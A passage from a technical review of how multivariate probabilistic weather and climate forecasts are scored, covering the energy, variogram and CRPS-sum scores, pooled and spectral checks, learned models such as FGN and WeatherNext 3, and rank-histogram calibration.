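Few real ensembles have 16,384 members, and small ensembles make errors much harder to detect. In the example with 1,000 places, the error raises the energy score by only 0.07%, but with unlimited members the average difference is more than three times its standard deviation, so one case would nearly always be enough to detect it. With 50 members for each forecast, the random choice of members adds far more noise, and detecting the same error would take about 1,900 cases. Marcotte and colleagues tested five common scores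 on 19 types of forecast error and found that, under realistic conditions, the scores often failed to distinguish the truth from seriously flawed forecasts.

A developer can also train a model on the energy score. In *STIPP*, Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model that makes hourly forecasts for 122 weather stations in and around the French Alps. One minimised the CRPS at each hour, and the other minimised the fair energy score of the whole 42-hour series at each station. The two versions had almost the same CRPS, but the second had a better energy score across the stations for all four weather variables, by about 1% for temperature and 4% for rain.

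The forecasts differed more than these figures suggest. In one rainfall forecast for Zermatt, the members of the CRPS-trained version were smooth curves stacked in order, as if each traced a quantile. The other version's members varied more realistically from hour to hour but still had too little rapid variation. Landry and colleagues doubt that the energy score would work as well for a full weather map, which has far more than 42 values.

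### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill introduced the *variogram score* in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015). It compares the observed difference between each pair of quantities with the difference the forecast leads one to expect:

VS(F, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)².

The weights wᵢⱼ let an evaluator emphasise some pairs, such as pairs of nearby places. The power p is usually 0.5 or 1. For an ensemble, the expected value is the average over the members.

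In the example with two towns, the observed difference in rainfall is always zero. With p = 1, the ensemble with members (0, 0) and (2, 2) has an expected difference of zero, so it gets a perfect score of 0. The shuffled ensemble has an expected difference of 2 mm, so each of the two terms for this pair adds (0 − 2)² = 4.

The variogram score is sensitive to dependence because the typical size of the difference between two quantities depends on how correlated they are. If two quantities have the same mean, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ), so lowering the correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the variance five times as large. In Ziel and Berk's example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, the score rose by about 25%.

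The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, because some wrong forecasts score as well as the correct one. The score depends only on differences between quantities, so a temperature forecast that is 10 °C too warm everywhere scores the same as a correct one. It uses the absolute values of those differences, so a forecast that the coast will be 3 °C warmer than inland scores the same as one that it will be 3 °C colder. Each term is the squared error of a mean, so only the average of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ matters. With p = 1, a forecast difference that is always 1 scores the same as one that is equally likely to be 0 or 2.

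A poor variogram score does not always mean that the correlations are wrong, either. If two normally distributed quantities have standard deviations of 1 and no correlation, their difference has variance 2. If both standard deviations are 2 and the correlation is 0.75, the variance of the difference is again 2, and the score is the same. An error in spread can therefore look like an error in correlation, or hide one. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) argues that knowing a score's limitations makes its results easier to interpret. The variogram score is easier to interpret alongside a score that responds to errors in the marginals, such as the CRPS.

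The choice of p matters too. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* tested this with eight models of financial data, using eight series each of exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices. The researchers generated outcomes from each model in turn, so they knew which forecast was right. For outcomes from a model with changing correlations, the researchers counted how often a wrong model scored better than the right one in a single case.

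| Score | Cases in which a wrong model scored better |
|---|---|
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 31–32% |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 39–42% |
| Energy score | 39–42% |
| Variogram score, p = 2 | 50–54% |

With p = 2, the score depends heavily on a few very large differences. It also had by far the largest average relative change of the four scores, which is further evidence that a large relative change does not make a score reliable.

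Pairs with little correlation mostly add noise. Landry and colleagues therefore computed the variogram score only for small groups of neighbouring stations.

### When the scores disagree about price paths

Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, forecast how the German price for a given hour of electricity moves during the last three hours before delivery. They trained a generative network on the energy score to produce whole price paths. They compared it with a simpler method that makes a single forecast and adds the errors from randomly chosen past days. This method also preserves dependence over time because it keeps each past day's errors together as a path.

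| Score, peak hours | Past-error method | Generative network |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 10.18 | 10.30 |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 34.06 | 33.46 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 38.43 | 34.76 |

The simpler method had a better energy score than the network, even though the network was trained on that score. Chen and colleagues suggest that the simpler method had less bias, while the network better captured how prices move together.

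Which of these matters more depends on what the forecast is for. Someone choosing when to sell a fixed amount of electricity needs to know when the price will be highest. An error that shifts the whole path up or down doesn't affect that choice, so the variogram score's insensitivity to such shifts is harmless. Chen and colleagues simulated a seller who sold at the moment when the most paths peaked. On a scale from 0 for always selling at the worst moment to 100 for always selling at the best, the network reached 52.3 and the simpler method 51.8. Always selling at the last moment reached 50.3, so neither method added much.

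### Scoring only the sum

Many studies of multivariate time series use the *CRPS-sum*, which Salinas and colleagues proposed in 2019. An evaluator sums the series within each member and the observed values, then computes the CRPS of the total. This suits someone who needs only the total, such as the output of all the solar plants together. It has serious gaps as a measure of the whole joint forecast because it uses only one of the many weightings in the energy score.

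*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with daily exchange rates for eight currencies. It compared GP-Copula, then a leading model, with two trivial forecasts. One averaged the latest rates of all eight currencies and used the result as the forecast for every currency, with a little random noise. The other repeated each currency's own latest rate, again with noise.

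| Forecast | CRPS-sum | Average CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Same rate for every currency | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Latest rate of each currency | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The first trivial forecast is useless for any single currency, but it beats GP-Copula on the CRPS-sum because its errors cancel in the total. The second beats GP-Copula on all three scores. This mainly shows that the latest exchange rate is hard to improve on and that GP-Copula failed to do so, and we learn little about the CRPS-sum from it.

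Koochali and colleagues also found that the CRPS-sum is much more sensitive to errors in correlation when the true correlation is negative. If two quantities have standard deviations of 1 and correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is 2(1 + ρ). This is small when the correlation is strongly negative, so the same error in ρ changes it by a larger proportion. The variogram score is much more sensitive when the true correlation is positive, because the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ). The table shows how much the expected score increases when a forecast of two normally distributed quantities has the wrong correlation.

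| Score | True −0.8, forecast 0.3 | True 0.8, forecast −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS | 0% | 0% |
| Energy score | 5% | 5% |
| CRPS-sum | 32% | 4% |
| Variogram score, p = 1 | 25% | 421% |

Koochali and colleagues recommend checking the CRPS of each series before using the CRPS-sum. Several of the papers they reviewed reported only the CRPS-sum.

### A sea-level model with skill at every station

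Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found a disagreement between scores. They trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges along the US East Coast, from Maine to Florida, two to twelve weeks ahead. Its inputs were recent sea levels, sea surface temperatures, winds and indices of large-scale climate patterns. They trained it on data from 1993 to 2018 and tested it on 184 starting dates between 2022 and 2025, with 500 members per forecast. They compared it with a climatological forecast made of 500 random draws from the training years for the same time of year.

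The diffusion model had a better CRPS than climatology at every station and lead time. Its energy score was better than climatology's at short lead times and about the same at eight and twelve weeks. But its variogram score, with p = 0.5, was worse than climatology's at every lead time.

Howard and Barnes then shuffled both ensembles to see how much of each score came from dependence between stations. Shuffling hardly changed the energy score, but it made the variogram score worse for both ensembles, significantly more for the diffusion model. They concluded that the diffusion model had learned a dependence structure that differed from climatology but was still wrong.

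Their shuffle test also points to a problem with the marginals. The diffusion model already had a worse variogram score than climatology, and shuffling widened the gap. The shuffled ensembles have no dependence between stations and differ only in their marginals, so the marginals alone are enough to make the model score worse, perhaps because it had the wrong spread or the wrong average difference between stations.

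This can happen even though the model had a good CRPS at every station. The largest deficit was for Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, where sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. If sea level varies by the same amount at both stations, the standard deviation of the difference between them is a fifth of the standard deviation at either one. An error of that size at one station would have little effect on its CRPS but would be as large as the typical variation in the difference.

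Rising sea level may also contribute to the disagreement. Howard and Barnes removed the seasonal cycle but do not mention removing the long-term trend. A model that receives recent sea levels can follow the rise, whereas climatological draws from 1993 to 2018 cannot. This would improve the model's CRPS relative to climatology, but any rise shared by all the stations cancels out of the variogram score.

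Under either explanation, the diffusion model got something wrong about the differences between stations, because a forecast with the correct joint distribution could not have a worse expected variogram score than climatology.

### Is the fault specific to learned models?

To find out whether more training data would help, Howard and Barnes used Lorenz-96, a set of 40 linked equations that behaves like a very simple chaotic atmosphere. They trained diffusion models on eight amounts of simulated data, equivalent to 0.7 to 170 years of weather, and tested each model on 500 starting states with 20-member ensembles.

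At a lead time equivalent to five days, more data improved both scores, but skill was always higher on the CRPS than on the variogram score. At ten days, CRPS skill kept growing with more data while variogram skill stayed near zero. At 15 days, both were near zero. A linear regression with correlated, normally distributed errors showed the same pattern.

They then compared several kinds of ensemble at a lead time of five days by dividing each one's variogram skill by its CRPS skill. One kind ran the Lorenz-96 equations from slightly different starting states. Another ran a neural network that makes single forecasts from slightly different starting states.

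| Ensemble | Variogram skill divided by CRPS skill |
|---|---|
| Lorenz-96 equations, very small starting differences | 1.02 |
| Lorenz-96 equations, same spread as the diffusion model | 0.91 |
| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Single-forecast network, both sizes of starting difference | 0.42–0.58 |

Howard and Barnes conclude that the gap is "a property of data-driven emulation" and that physics-based ensembles largely avoid it. But a perfect forecast can have a ratio much lower than 1, the value their conclusion treats as the sign of a good joint forecast. Suppose all the quantities are normally distributed, and the same share of the variance is predictable at each place and in each difference between places. An infinitely large ensemble drawn from the true distribution would have the following skill relative to climatology, with p = 0.5 for the variogram score.

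| Share of variance that is predictable | CRPS skill | Variogram skill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.03 |

The two skills grow at different rates as the predictable share of the variance, r, increases. CRPS skill is 1 − √(1 − r), which is about r/2 when r is small. The variogram score ignores the sign of each difference, which is the easiest thing to predict when predictability is low, so its skill is only about 0.7r². Even a perfect ensemble would therefore show near-zero variogram skill alongside modest CRPS skill when predictability is low, as the ten-day forecasts do. A perfect ensemble would match the diffusion model's ratio of 0.75 if just over 60% of the variance were predictable.

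The comparison also gave the physics-based ensemble a large advantage, because it used the same equations that had generated the outcomes. If its members start very close to the true state, its forecasts should be almost exact after five days, so both skills and their ratio are close to 1. Matching the ensemble's spread to that of the diffusion model did not remove the advantage, since the outcome still started from the centre of the ensemble and would tend to stay closer to the ensemble mean than a typical member would. Real physics-based models have errors in their equations, and Howard and Barnes did not test such a model.

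They do cite independent evidence that learned models can misrepresent dependence. Slivinski and colleagues (2025) used AI weather models in a system that repeatedly combines forecasts with new observations using the ensemble's covariances. The AI models amplified these covariances so much that the forecasts became unstable. This makes a weakness in learned models plausible, but the Lorenz-96 ratios do not establish it. A fairer test would compare learned models with imperfect physics-based models with the same CRPS skill, and would correct the marginals of both before scoring their dependence.

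## Checks of spatial structure

The energy and variogram scores each reduce the evaluation of a whole map to one number, so a poor score reveals little about what went wrong. Forecast users often need a more specific quantity, such as the total rainfall over a river basin for flood forecasting or the wind speed at the turbines for running a wind farm. An evaluator can test the forecast of such a quantity directly by calculating it from each ensemble member and from the observed map, then scoring the ensemble values against the observed one.

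### Transforming first, then scoring

Let T be any function that turns a map into one or more numbers, such as the total rainfall over a basin. Applying T to every member gives a new ensemble, with distribution T(F). The new score is

S_T(F, y) = S(T(F), T(y)).

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* proves that S_T is proper whenever S is. If the observed map Y follows the distribution G, then T(Y) follows T(G). Because S is proper, no forecast of T(Y) has a better expected score than T(G), which is the forecast that G implies for T(Y). A sum of such scores with non-negative weights is also proper, because the true distribution gives the best expected score on every term. The variogram score is a sum of this kind. For each pair of places, it transforms the map to |xᵢ − xⱼ|ᵖ and takes the squared error of the forecast mean,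 then adds the results over all pairs.

The resulting score is usually not strictly proper, because T discards information. Many different rainfall maps have the same basin total, and a score for the total is the same for all of them. But the score is much easier to interpret, since a poor score for the basin total means the forecast of that total is poor.

The proof requires the evaluator to transform the whole ensemble and then apply a proper score. Some older methods for comparing maps do neither. One of them, SAL, compares the structure, amplitude and location of rain areas. Its ensemble version puts the mean forecast into formulas for which the mean is not optimal, so a forecaster who issues the true distribution can score worse than one who does not.

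### Pooled scores

The *pooled CRPS* is the CRPS applied to the average or maximum over a patch around each point, rather than to the value at the point itself. Rasp and colleagues centre a patch on every grid point and keep the patches roughly equal in area. They also weight the results by latitude, because grid points are closer together towards the poles.

In the earlier example of two towns that always get the same rainfall, either 0 or 2 mm, the correct ensemble and its shuffled version had the same CRPS in each town. Their scores differ after pooling. The average over the two towns is 0 or 2 mm in the correct ensemble but 1 mm in every member of the shuffled one, so the CRPS of the average is 0.5 mm for the correct ensemble and 1 mm for the shuffled one. The maximum gives the same two scores on average, because every shuffled member has a maximum of 2 mm, which is correct on wet days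 but 2 mm too high on dry days.

The effect grows with the size of the patch. Suppose a patch has n points, each with standard deviation σ, and an average correlation of ρ between pairs of points. The variance of the patch average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If 100 points in a patch each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation 0.5, the patch average has a standard deviation of 0.71σ. A forecast that treats the points as independent gives it a standard deviation of 0.1σ. If both distributions are normal, this forecast's CRPS for the patch average is 29% worse than the true distribution's, while its energy score for all 100 points is about 2% worse. A forecaster who cares about the patch average would therefore see a serious fault by checking its CRPS.

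The maximum is sensitive to other errors. The largest of 100 independent normal values is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If all 100 values are always equal, the largest is on average equal to the mean. Forecasts with too little correlation therefore predict peaks that are too high, and blurred forecasts predict peaks that are too low.

Pooling also reduces the double penalty, because moving a storm within a patch does not change the patch average. For the same reason, it hides errors smaller than the patch. Adding a fine chequerboard of +1 and −1 to a forecast map barely changes the patch averages, although it raises the patch maxima.

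A related option is to keep all the values in each patch and compute their energy score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* tested this on simulated maps of 20 by 20 points, using forecasts with the right marginals but the wrong dependence. The energy score of the whole map did not significantly separate the true distribution from forecasts that were too rough or too smooth, but the average energy score over small patches did. The variogram score was more sensitive, and a score based on squares of four neighbouring points was the most sensitive in this experiment, though it would miss an error that affects only distant points.

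### Derived quantities

Weather models usually forecast wind as a west–east component u and a south–north component v. The distribution of wind speed, √(u² + v²), depends on how the two vary together. Suppose the wind will blow at 10 m/s either from the west or from the south, with equal chance, so that one component is 10 m/s and the other is 0. Shuffling the components independently preserves both marginals but gives speeds of 0, 10 and 14.1 m/s with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The CRPS of each component stays the same, while the CRPS of the speed rises from 0 to 0.88 m/s.

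Differences between levels of the atmosphere provide a similar test. The height where the pressure is 300 hPa minus the height where it is 500 hPa is the thickness of the layer of air between them, which depends on the layer's temperature. If a model forecasts each height well but gets their correlation wrong, its forecasts of the thickness will have the wrong spread.

Each derived quantity checks only one aspect of the dependence. Wind speed contains no information about direction, and an error that raises both heights equally does not change the thickness.

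### Power spectra

An evaluator computes a power spectrum by writing the map as a sum of waves of different wavelengths and recording the squared amplitude at each wavelength, discarding the positions of the crests. A blurred map has too little power at short wavelengths, and a noisy one has too much.

Spectra must be computed from individual ensemble members, because averaging the members blurs the forecast even when the ensemble is perfect. Price and colleagues found that single GenCast samples closely matched the spectrum of the real weather even 15 days ahead, while the average of 50 samples lacked power at short wavelengths.

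A forecast can have a perfect spectrum and no skill. If a forecaster issued the weather map for the same date in a randomly chosen past year, the average spectrum would be right because the maps are real weather. Reassigning forecasts to different days would not change their average spectrum, but it would make a skilful forecaster's score much worse, because a score compares each forecast with its own outcome. A single wave with the right amplitude but crests where the troughs should be has a perfect spectrum and four times the squared error of a forecast that leaves the wave out.

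A correct spectrum does not guarantee realistic weather. Randomly shifting the crests of each wave in a real weather map, while keeping the amplitudes fixed, leaves the spectrum unchanged. But it destroys the fronts and cyclones, because they exist only where many waves line up.

An evaluator can turn a spectrum into a proper score by using it as the transformation T. The evaluator computes a spectrum for every ensemble member and for the observed map, then scores the ensemble of spectra against the observed one. Sebastian Buschow and colleagues did this in 2019 with the energy score and wavelets, which are short waves confined to one part of the map. The score detected errors of scale well. Two of their other scores, which compared the spectra in different ways, were improper.

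### How FGN learned spatial structure from single locations

In June 2025, Alet and colleagues used these checks to compare FGN with GenCast. FGN, a Google DeepMind model that combines four separately trained networks, is trained with the fair CRPS at single locations, which does not depend on how places vary together within a forecast step. GenCast instead learns the joint distribution of the next weather state explicitly. The comparison used 56-member ensembles from both models for all of 2023 and patches from 120 km to 3,828 km across.

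| Quantity scored with the CRPS | FGN's average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Values at single locations | 6.5% |
| Averages over patches | 8.7% |
| Maxima over patches | 7.5% |
| Wind speed 10 m above the ground | 4.8% |
| Height difference, 300 to 500 hPa | 7.8% |

FGN was better for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, level and lead time at single locations, 99.9% of patch averages and 99% of patch maxima. Its gains for the two derived quantities were largest at short lead times (10.4% and 15.6%) and shrank to 1–2% at long ones.

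FGN also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately than GenCast. Between three and five and a half days ahead, the error in FGN's average cyclone track was about the same as GenCast's error one day earlier in the forecast. A small part of this advantage comes from FGN's six-hour steps, which make storms easier to follow than GenCast's 12-hour steps. However, a version of FGN with 12-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast from day two onwards.

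The gains in pooled scores do not by themselves show that a model represents spatial dependence better. A model that predicts the position of a low-pressure system more accurately will improve both at single points and over patches, even if it represents spatial dependence no better than its competitor. But the results do rule out a gross failure, because a forecast with good marginals and errors that were independent between points would have scored very badly on patch averages, as in the calculation with 100 points.

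FGN's advantage over GenCast could have come mostly from its size, since each of its networks had about 180 million parameters and GenCast had 57 million in total. The later stages of FGN's training also used forecasts several steps ahead, which indirectly penalizes unrealistic spatial structure. Tomorrow's weather at one place depends on today's weather at many places, so a model that produces unrealistic maps will make worse forecasts at single locations a few steps later. Alet and colleagues therefore trained a single network of GenCast's size, with 12-hour steps and a loss that covered only one step. This network still beat GenCast on more than 90% of targets, by 2.7% on average, and generally did better on the pooled and derived quantities too. Multi-step training raised the average gain to 4%.

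### Why it works, and why it might not

FGN's output contains 84 values at each of about a million grid points, or 87 million in all. For a given starting state, all the randomness in a step comes from 32 random numbers, which enter the network at every layer and affect every location through the same learned weights. The whole map can therefore vary in only 32 directions, and the network cannot add separate noise to each grid point. Alet and colleagues speculate that the easiest way to get the right spread everywhere under this constraint is to learn how values at different places actually vary together.

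They add that nothing guarantees this. Suppose the temperatures in two neighbouring towns always rise and fall together, each with a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A network with a single standard normal random number z could correctly forecast 15 + 2z for both towns, but it could also forecast 15 + 2z for one and 15 − 2z for the other. Both forecasts have perfect marginals and the same CRPS, although the second makes one town warm whenever the other is cold. Sharing the noise makes the forecasts for the two towns depend on each other, but the loss does not determine how. FGN probably avoids the second solution because neighbouring points have similar inputs and pass through the same weights, so they tend to respond to the noise in the same way.

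The constraint can also be too tight. Thunderstorms on different continents develop more or less independently, and a network has difficulty making hundreds of them vary independently using 32 numbers. The constraint loosens as the forecast goes on because every step uses new random numbers, and after ten days a member has used 1,280 of them.

Some of FGN's maps showed a faint honeycomb artifact that follows the mesh on which the network does its internal calculations. It was clearest in humidity high in the atmosphere, which has a low weight in the loss. Alet and colleagues suspect that the small number of random inputs created false links between neighbouring points, and that slightly more inputs might help.

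Maps and spectra revealed different problems, so an evaluator who used only one of them would have missed something. The honeycomb was visible in humidity maps but barely affected the humidity spectra. The spectra of smoother quantities, such as the height of the 500 hPa level, had distinct kinks at wavelengths of around 100 km, but the maps looked normal because these waves contribute so little to the total variation.

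While validating the model on forecasts for 2022, the team also noticed from the average spectra that one training run had produced a network whose forecasts sometimes became unstable. Even a few unstable forecasts can stand out at the shortest wavelengths, where real weather has very little power. The team discarded the network and trained a replacement from a different random starting point.

### What WeatherNext 3 changed

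WeatherNext 3, which followed in September 2026, keeps the single-location CRPS and the small set of random numbers shared by the whole map. But Rasp and colleagues found that, for rain and cloud, individual members could be too high or too low across the whole globe. The single-location loss does not penalize this as long as the members have the right spread at each place. They added a second term for these variables, the CRPS of the global average, with 0.3 times the weight of the original term. This effectively removed the problem for some variables, but it worsened the honeycomb patterns in temperature and humidity at weather stations, so they left it out for those.

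WeatherNext 3's rainfall forecasts did not systematically lose skill relative to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble as the pooling patches grew, for either averages or maxima. Rasp and colleagues used a NASA satellite product as the truth for this comparison. WeatherNext 3 also trains on that product, so the test is not fully independent.

Individual members still have visible faults. Hexagonal patterns appear in most variables and are worst in the rainfall and station forecasts. The patterns remain visible in the ensemble mean but are fainter in the median. The station forecasts also jump every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers. Between hours 12 and 13, for example, one member may become warmer almost everywhere while another becomes colder. Rasp and colleagues attribute these faults to the loss, which lets the model "cheat" on dependence to improve its skill at single points.

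Quantiles at a single place are largely free of these patterns except in Antarctica, so a farmer can rely on them for the chance of frost at one site. A grid operator estimating demand across a whole country is worse off, because a bias shared by every town does not average out. An hourly temperature path from a single ensemble member could also mislead someone planning around sudden changes.

### Scoring large and small scales separately

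The opposite fault is too much independent variation between neighbouring points. ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS receives separate random numbers at every point of its internal grid, and its maps contained too much fine detail. The ordinary loss could not correct this because the CRPS at single points contains no information about wavelength, as Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel showed with their sine-wave example. They designed their multi-scale loss to correct it.

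The new loss first smooths each map with an operator D and splits it into two parts:

large scales = D(x), small scales = x − D(x).

The loss then computes the almost fair CRPS of each part at every point and adds the two. In AIFS-CRPS, D is a weighted average over nearby points, with weights that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight grid spacings, or about 240 km. This smoothing preserves 88% of the amplitude of a wave 3,000 km long but only 1% of that of a wave 500 km long. A forecast with waves of the wrong length therefore puts too much variation in one part and too little in the other, and the loss penalizes both errors.

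Lang and colleagues compared the spectra of forecasts from models trained with the two losses. Realism improved most for smooth quantities such as the height of the 500 hPa level, but some mismatch remained at the smallest scales. Using more than two scales might reduce this mismatch further. The loss still checks only single points within each part, so it rules out some wrong dependence structures but not all.

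Climate modellers have used a similar idea to add local detail to coarse global projections. In *EnScale*, Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate regional climate models over central Europe. The first network produces maps of 8 by 8 cells, and later ones double the resolution until the maps have 128 by 128 cells. They trained each network with the energy score. Starting with small maps should help, because the energy score is less sensitive to dependence between cells when maps are large. The method was competitive with other machine-learning approaches and used about a tenth of the computation. They also built a version that links each day to the previous one. Linking days only on the coarsest maps worked almost as well as linking them at every resolution.

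### Scoring paths through time

Most of these checks examine one moment at a time, so a forecast could pass them even if its members jump implausibly from hour to hour. *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (Dodson and Dutta, 2025) proposes a score for whole paths. It uses a path's *signature*, an infinite list of numbers that describes how several quantities change together.

The first numbers in the list are the total changes in each quantity. The next, the second-order terms, reflect the order of those changes. Suppose temperature and humidity each rise by one unit, one after the other. One second-order term adds up each small change in humidity, multiplied by the amount temperature has already risen. This term is 1 if temperature rises first and 0 if humidity does, although both paths start and end at the same values. Later terms describe more complicated patterns and have no simple interpretation.

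A signature does not change if the whole path shifts up or down, or if the same changes happen faster. Both would be serious omissions in a weather score, so Dodson and Dutta add a fixed starting point of zero to every path and include time as an extra quantity. They then measure the similarity K of two paths by multiplying their signatures term by term and adding up the products. An equation gives the result without anyone having to compute the infinite list. The score is

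E K(X, X′) − 2 E K(X, y),

where X and X′ are independent paths from the forecast and y is the observed path. Like the energy score, it belongs to the family of kernel scores. The signs are reversed because K measures similarity instead of distance. Dodson and Dutta prove that it is strictly proper under certain technical conditions.

Dodson and Dutta used the score to compare existing models on a sample of starting dates from 2020. Its results mostly matched those of the CRPS and squared error, with some exceptions. For near-surface wind outside the tropics, the AI weather model FuXi had a larger squared error at long lead times than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble. On a distance based on signatures, FuXi's results improved as the paths became longer. They take this to mean that FuXi's paths were more realistic even where its values were less accurate. This is plausible because an ensemble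 mean is too smooth to be a possible path. But a 15-day path also includes the early days, so its score is not directly comparable with an error on day 15.

They also trained a small model on the score, using the height of the 500 hPa level on a very coarse grid. They state in the abstract that it outperforms climatology for paths of up to 15 steps. At 15 steps, however, its predictions explained almost none of the variation in the outcomes, which is no better than the climatological mean. They also point out that the model's CRPS was well below the historical spread, but a climatological forecast would achieve this too, since its CRPS is only 0.56 standard deviations for a normally distributed quantity. The experiment shows that a model can be trained on the score, but not yet that this gives better forecasts than training on other losses. Rainfall is harder to handle because its long runs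 of zeros require different calculations that take more computation.

### Known errors on synthetic maps

With real forecasts, nobody knows exactly which errors affect a score. Skok and Pic therefore built 31 artificial situations with known errors (published in September 2026). Each "map" is a line of 101 points with values between 0 and 100. In their main comparisons, the observed value is 50 everywhere except for a smooth bump that reaches 70 at point 25. The forecasts have 1,000 members whose values tend to rise and fall together along the whole line.

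| Forecast | Squared error of the mean | Average CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump in the right place | 0.3 | 2.44 | 25.2 |
| No bump, extra spread in the right place | 63.9 | 4.25 | 57.8 |
| No bump | 64.5 | 4.50 | 59.8 |
| No bump, extra spread 25 points away | 64.4 | 4.95 | 62.8 |
| Bump 25 points away | 110.0 | 5.98 | 82.4 |
| Dip instead of a bump, 50 points away | 132.8 | 6.69 | 80.4 |
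| Bump 50 points away | 136.2 | 6.81 | 91.9 |

On all three scores, a forecast with no bump beat one that put the bump 25 points away. The two kinds of forecast scored equally when the bump was misplaced by about 15 points, or one and a half times its width parameter. The double penalty remained even under the energy score, which takes the whole line into account. When a forecaster was unsure about the bump but knew where something unusual may happen, adding spread there scored better on the CRPS and the energy score than giving no warning.

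The energy score and the average CRPS ranked the forecasts identically in four of the five experiments. In the fifth, which tested location, they disagreed only about whether the dip was worse than the bump 25 points away. The experiments were not designed to test whether the energy score adds much to the average CRPS. The competing forecasts differed in their marginals but had the same kind of dependence, so the energy score had few differences in dependence to detect. When Skok and Pic gave the members rougher shapes without changing the marginals, the energy score became less sensitive to large displacements.

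Skok and Pic also tried the *fraction skill score*, which compares the forecast and observed shares of points above a threshold in each neighbourhood and runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect). With a threshold of 55 and neighbourhoods of ten points, the forecast with the bump 25 points away scored 0.27 and the forecasts with no bump scored 0, so this score does reward a near miss. But it also gave 0.91 to a forecast with a broad plateau of high values where the bump should have been, although every other score ranked that forecast last among three very poor ones. Skok and Pic applied the score to the ensemble mean, which does not account for the spread. Computing the share above the threshold for each member and scoring those shares with the CRPS would account for the spread and give a proper score, although it would still not measure how far the values exceed the threshold.

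## How calibration is checked

A score combines calibration and sharpness, so an evaluator can't tell from a poor score whether the forecasts were too narrow, too wide or too high. To check for these faults, the evaluator records where each outcome fell within its predictive distribution. A single position means little, since even a perfect forecast sometimes has an outcome in its tail, but over many calibrated forecasts the positions should be spread evenly.

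### PIT histograms and rank histograms

If a forecast has a cumulative distribution function F, the position of the outcome y in the forecast distribution is F(y), called the *probability integral transform* (PIT). Suppose a temperature forecast is a normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the outcome is 21 °C. The forecast gave a 69% probability to temperatures up to 21 °C, so the PIT value is 0.69. If forecasts are correct, 10% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, 20% below the 20% quantile and so on, so the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. To check this, an evaluator divides the range into equal bins and counts the values in each. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes 10 or 20 bins as generally adequate.

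For an ensemble, the evaluator finds the rank of the outcome among the members, which is one plus the number of members below it. With M members, there are M + 1 possible ranks. The *rank histogram* counts how often each rank occurs.

For rainfall, the outcome and several members are often exactly zero, so they tie. The evaluator then picks at random among the ranks that the outcome could take, as in this example with three members.

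| Members (mm) | Outcome (mm) | Possible ranks | Recorded rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 5 | 0 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 (random) |
| 0, 2, 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1 (random) |

Without random tie-breaking, a perfect forecast can look wrong. *RainAtlas* (2026), a dataset for adding detail to coarse rainfall maps, comes with a rank formula that counts only the members strictly below the outcome, so every dry outcome gets rank 1. In a place that is dry 60% of the time, a perfect nine-member ensemble would have at least 60% of its outcomes in the first bin instead of 10%. The histogram would be L-shaped, a pattern that *RainAtlas* attributes to forecasts of too much rain.

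### Why the ranks should be uniform

The outcome and the members are *exchangeable* if swapping the outcome with any member leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This holds when all of them are independent draws from the same distribution. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the ranks are uniform if the outcome and the members are exchangeable.

We sort the M + 1 values, using an independent random number for each value to break ties. Exactly one value takes position r, so the values' probabilities of taking that position add up to 1. These probabilities are equal because the values are exchangeable, so the outcome has rank r with probability 1/(M + 1).

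The proof holds for each forecast separately, whatever its distribution, so an evaluator can pool the ranks from calm and stormy days. The evaluator may also discard cases, provided the rule for discarding them treats the outcome and the members alike. Removing members that look unrealistic violates this condition.

### Reading the shape

Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The table shows where the PIT values fall for four normal forecasts.

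| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle 80% | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Half the correct spread | 26.1% | 47.8% | 26.1% |
| Twice the correct spread | 0.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| Correct spread, 0.5 too high | 21.7% | 74.5% | 3.7% |

An underdispersed forecast gives a U-shaped histogram because too many outcomes land in the forecast's tails, while an overdispersed one gives a hump-shaped histogram. If forecasts are too high, outcomes tend to have low ranks and the histogram slopes down to the right. If forecasts are too low, it slopes up to the right.

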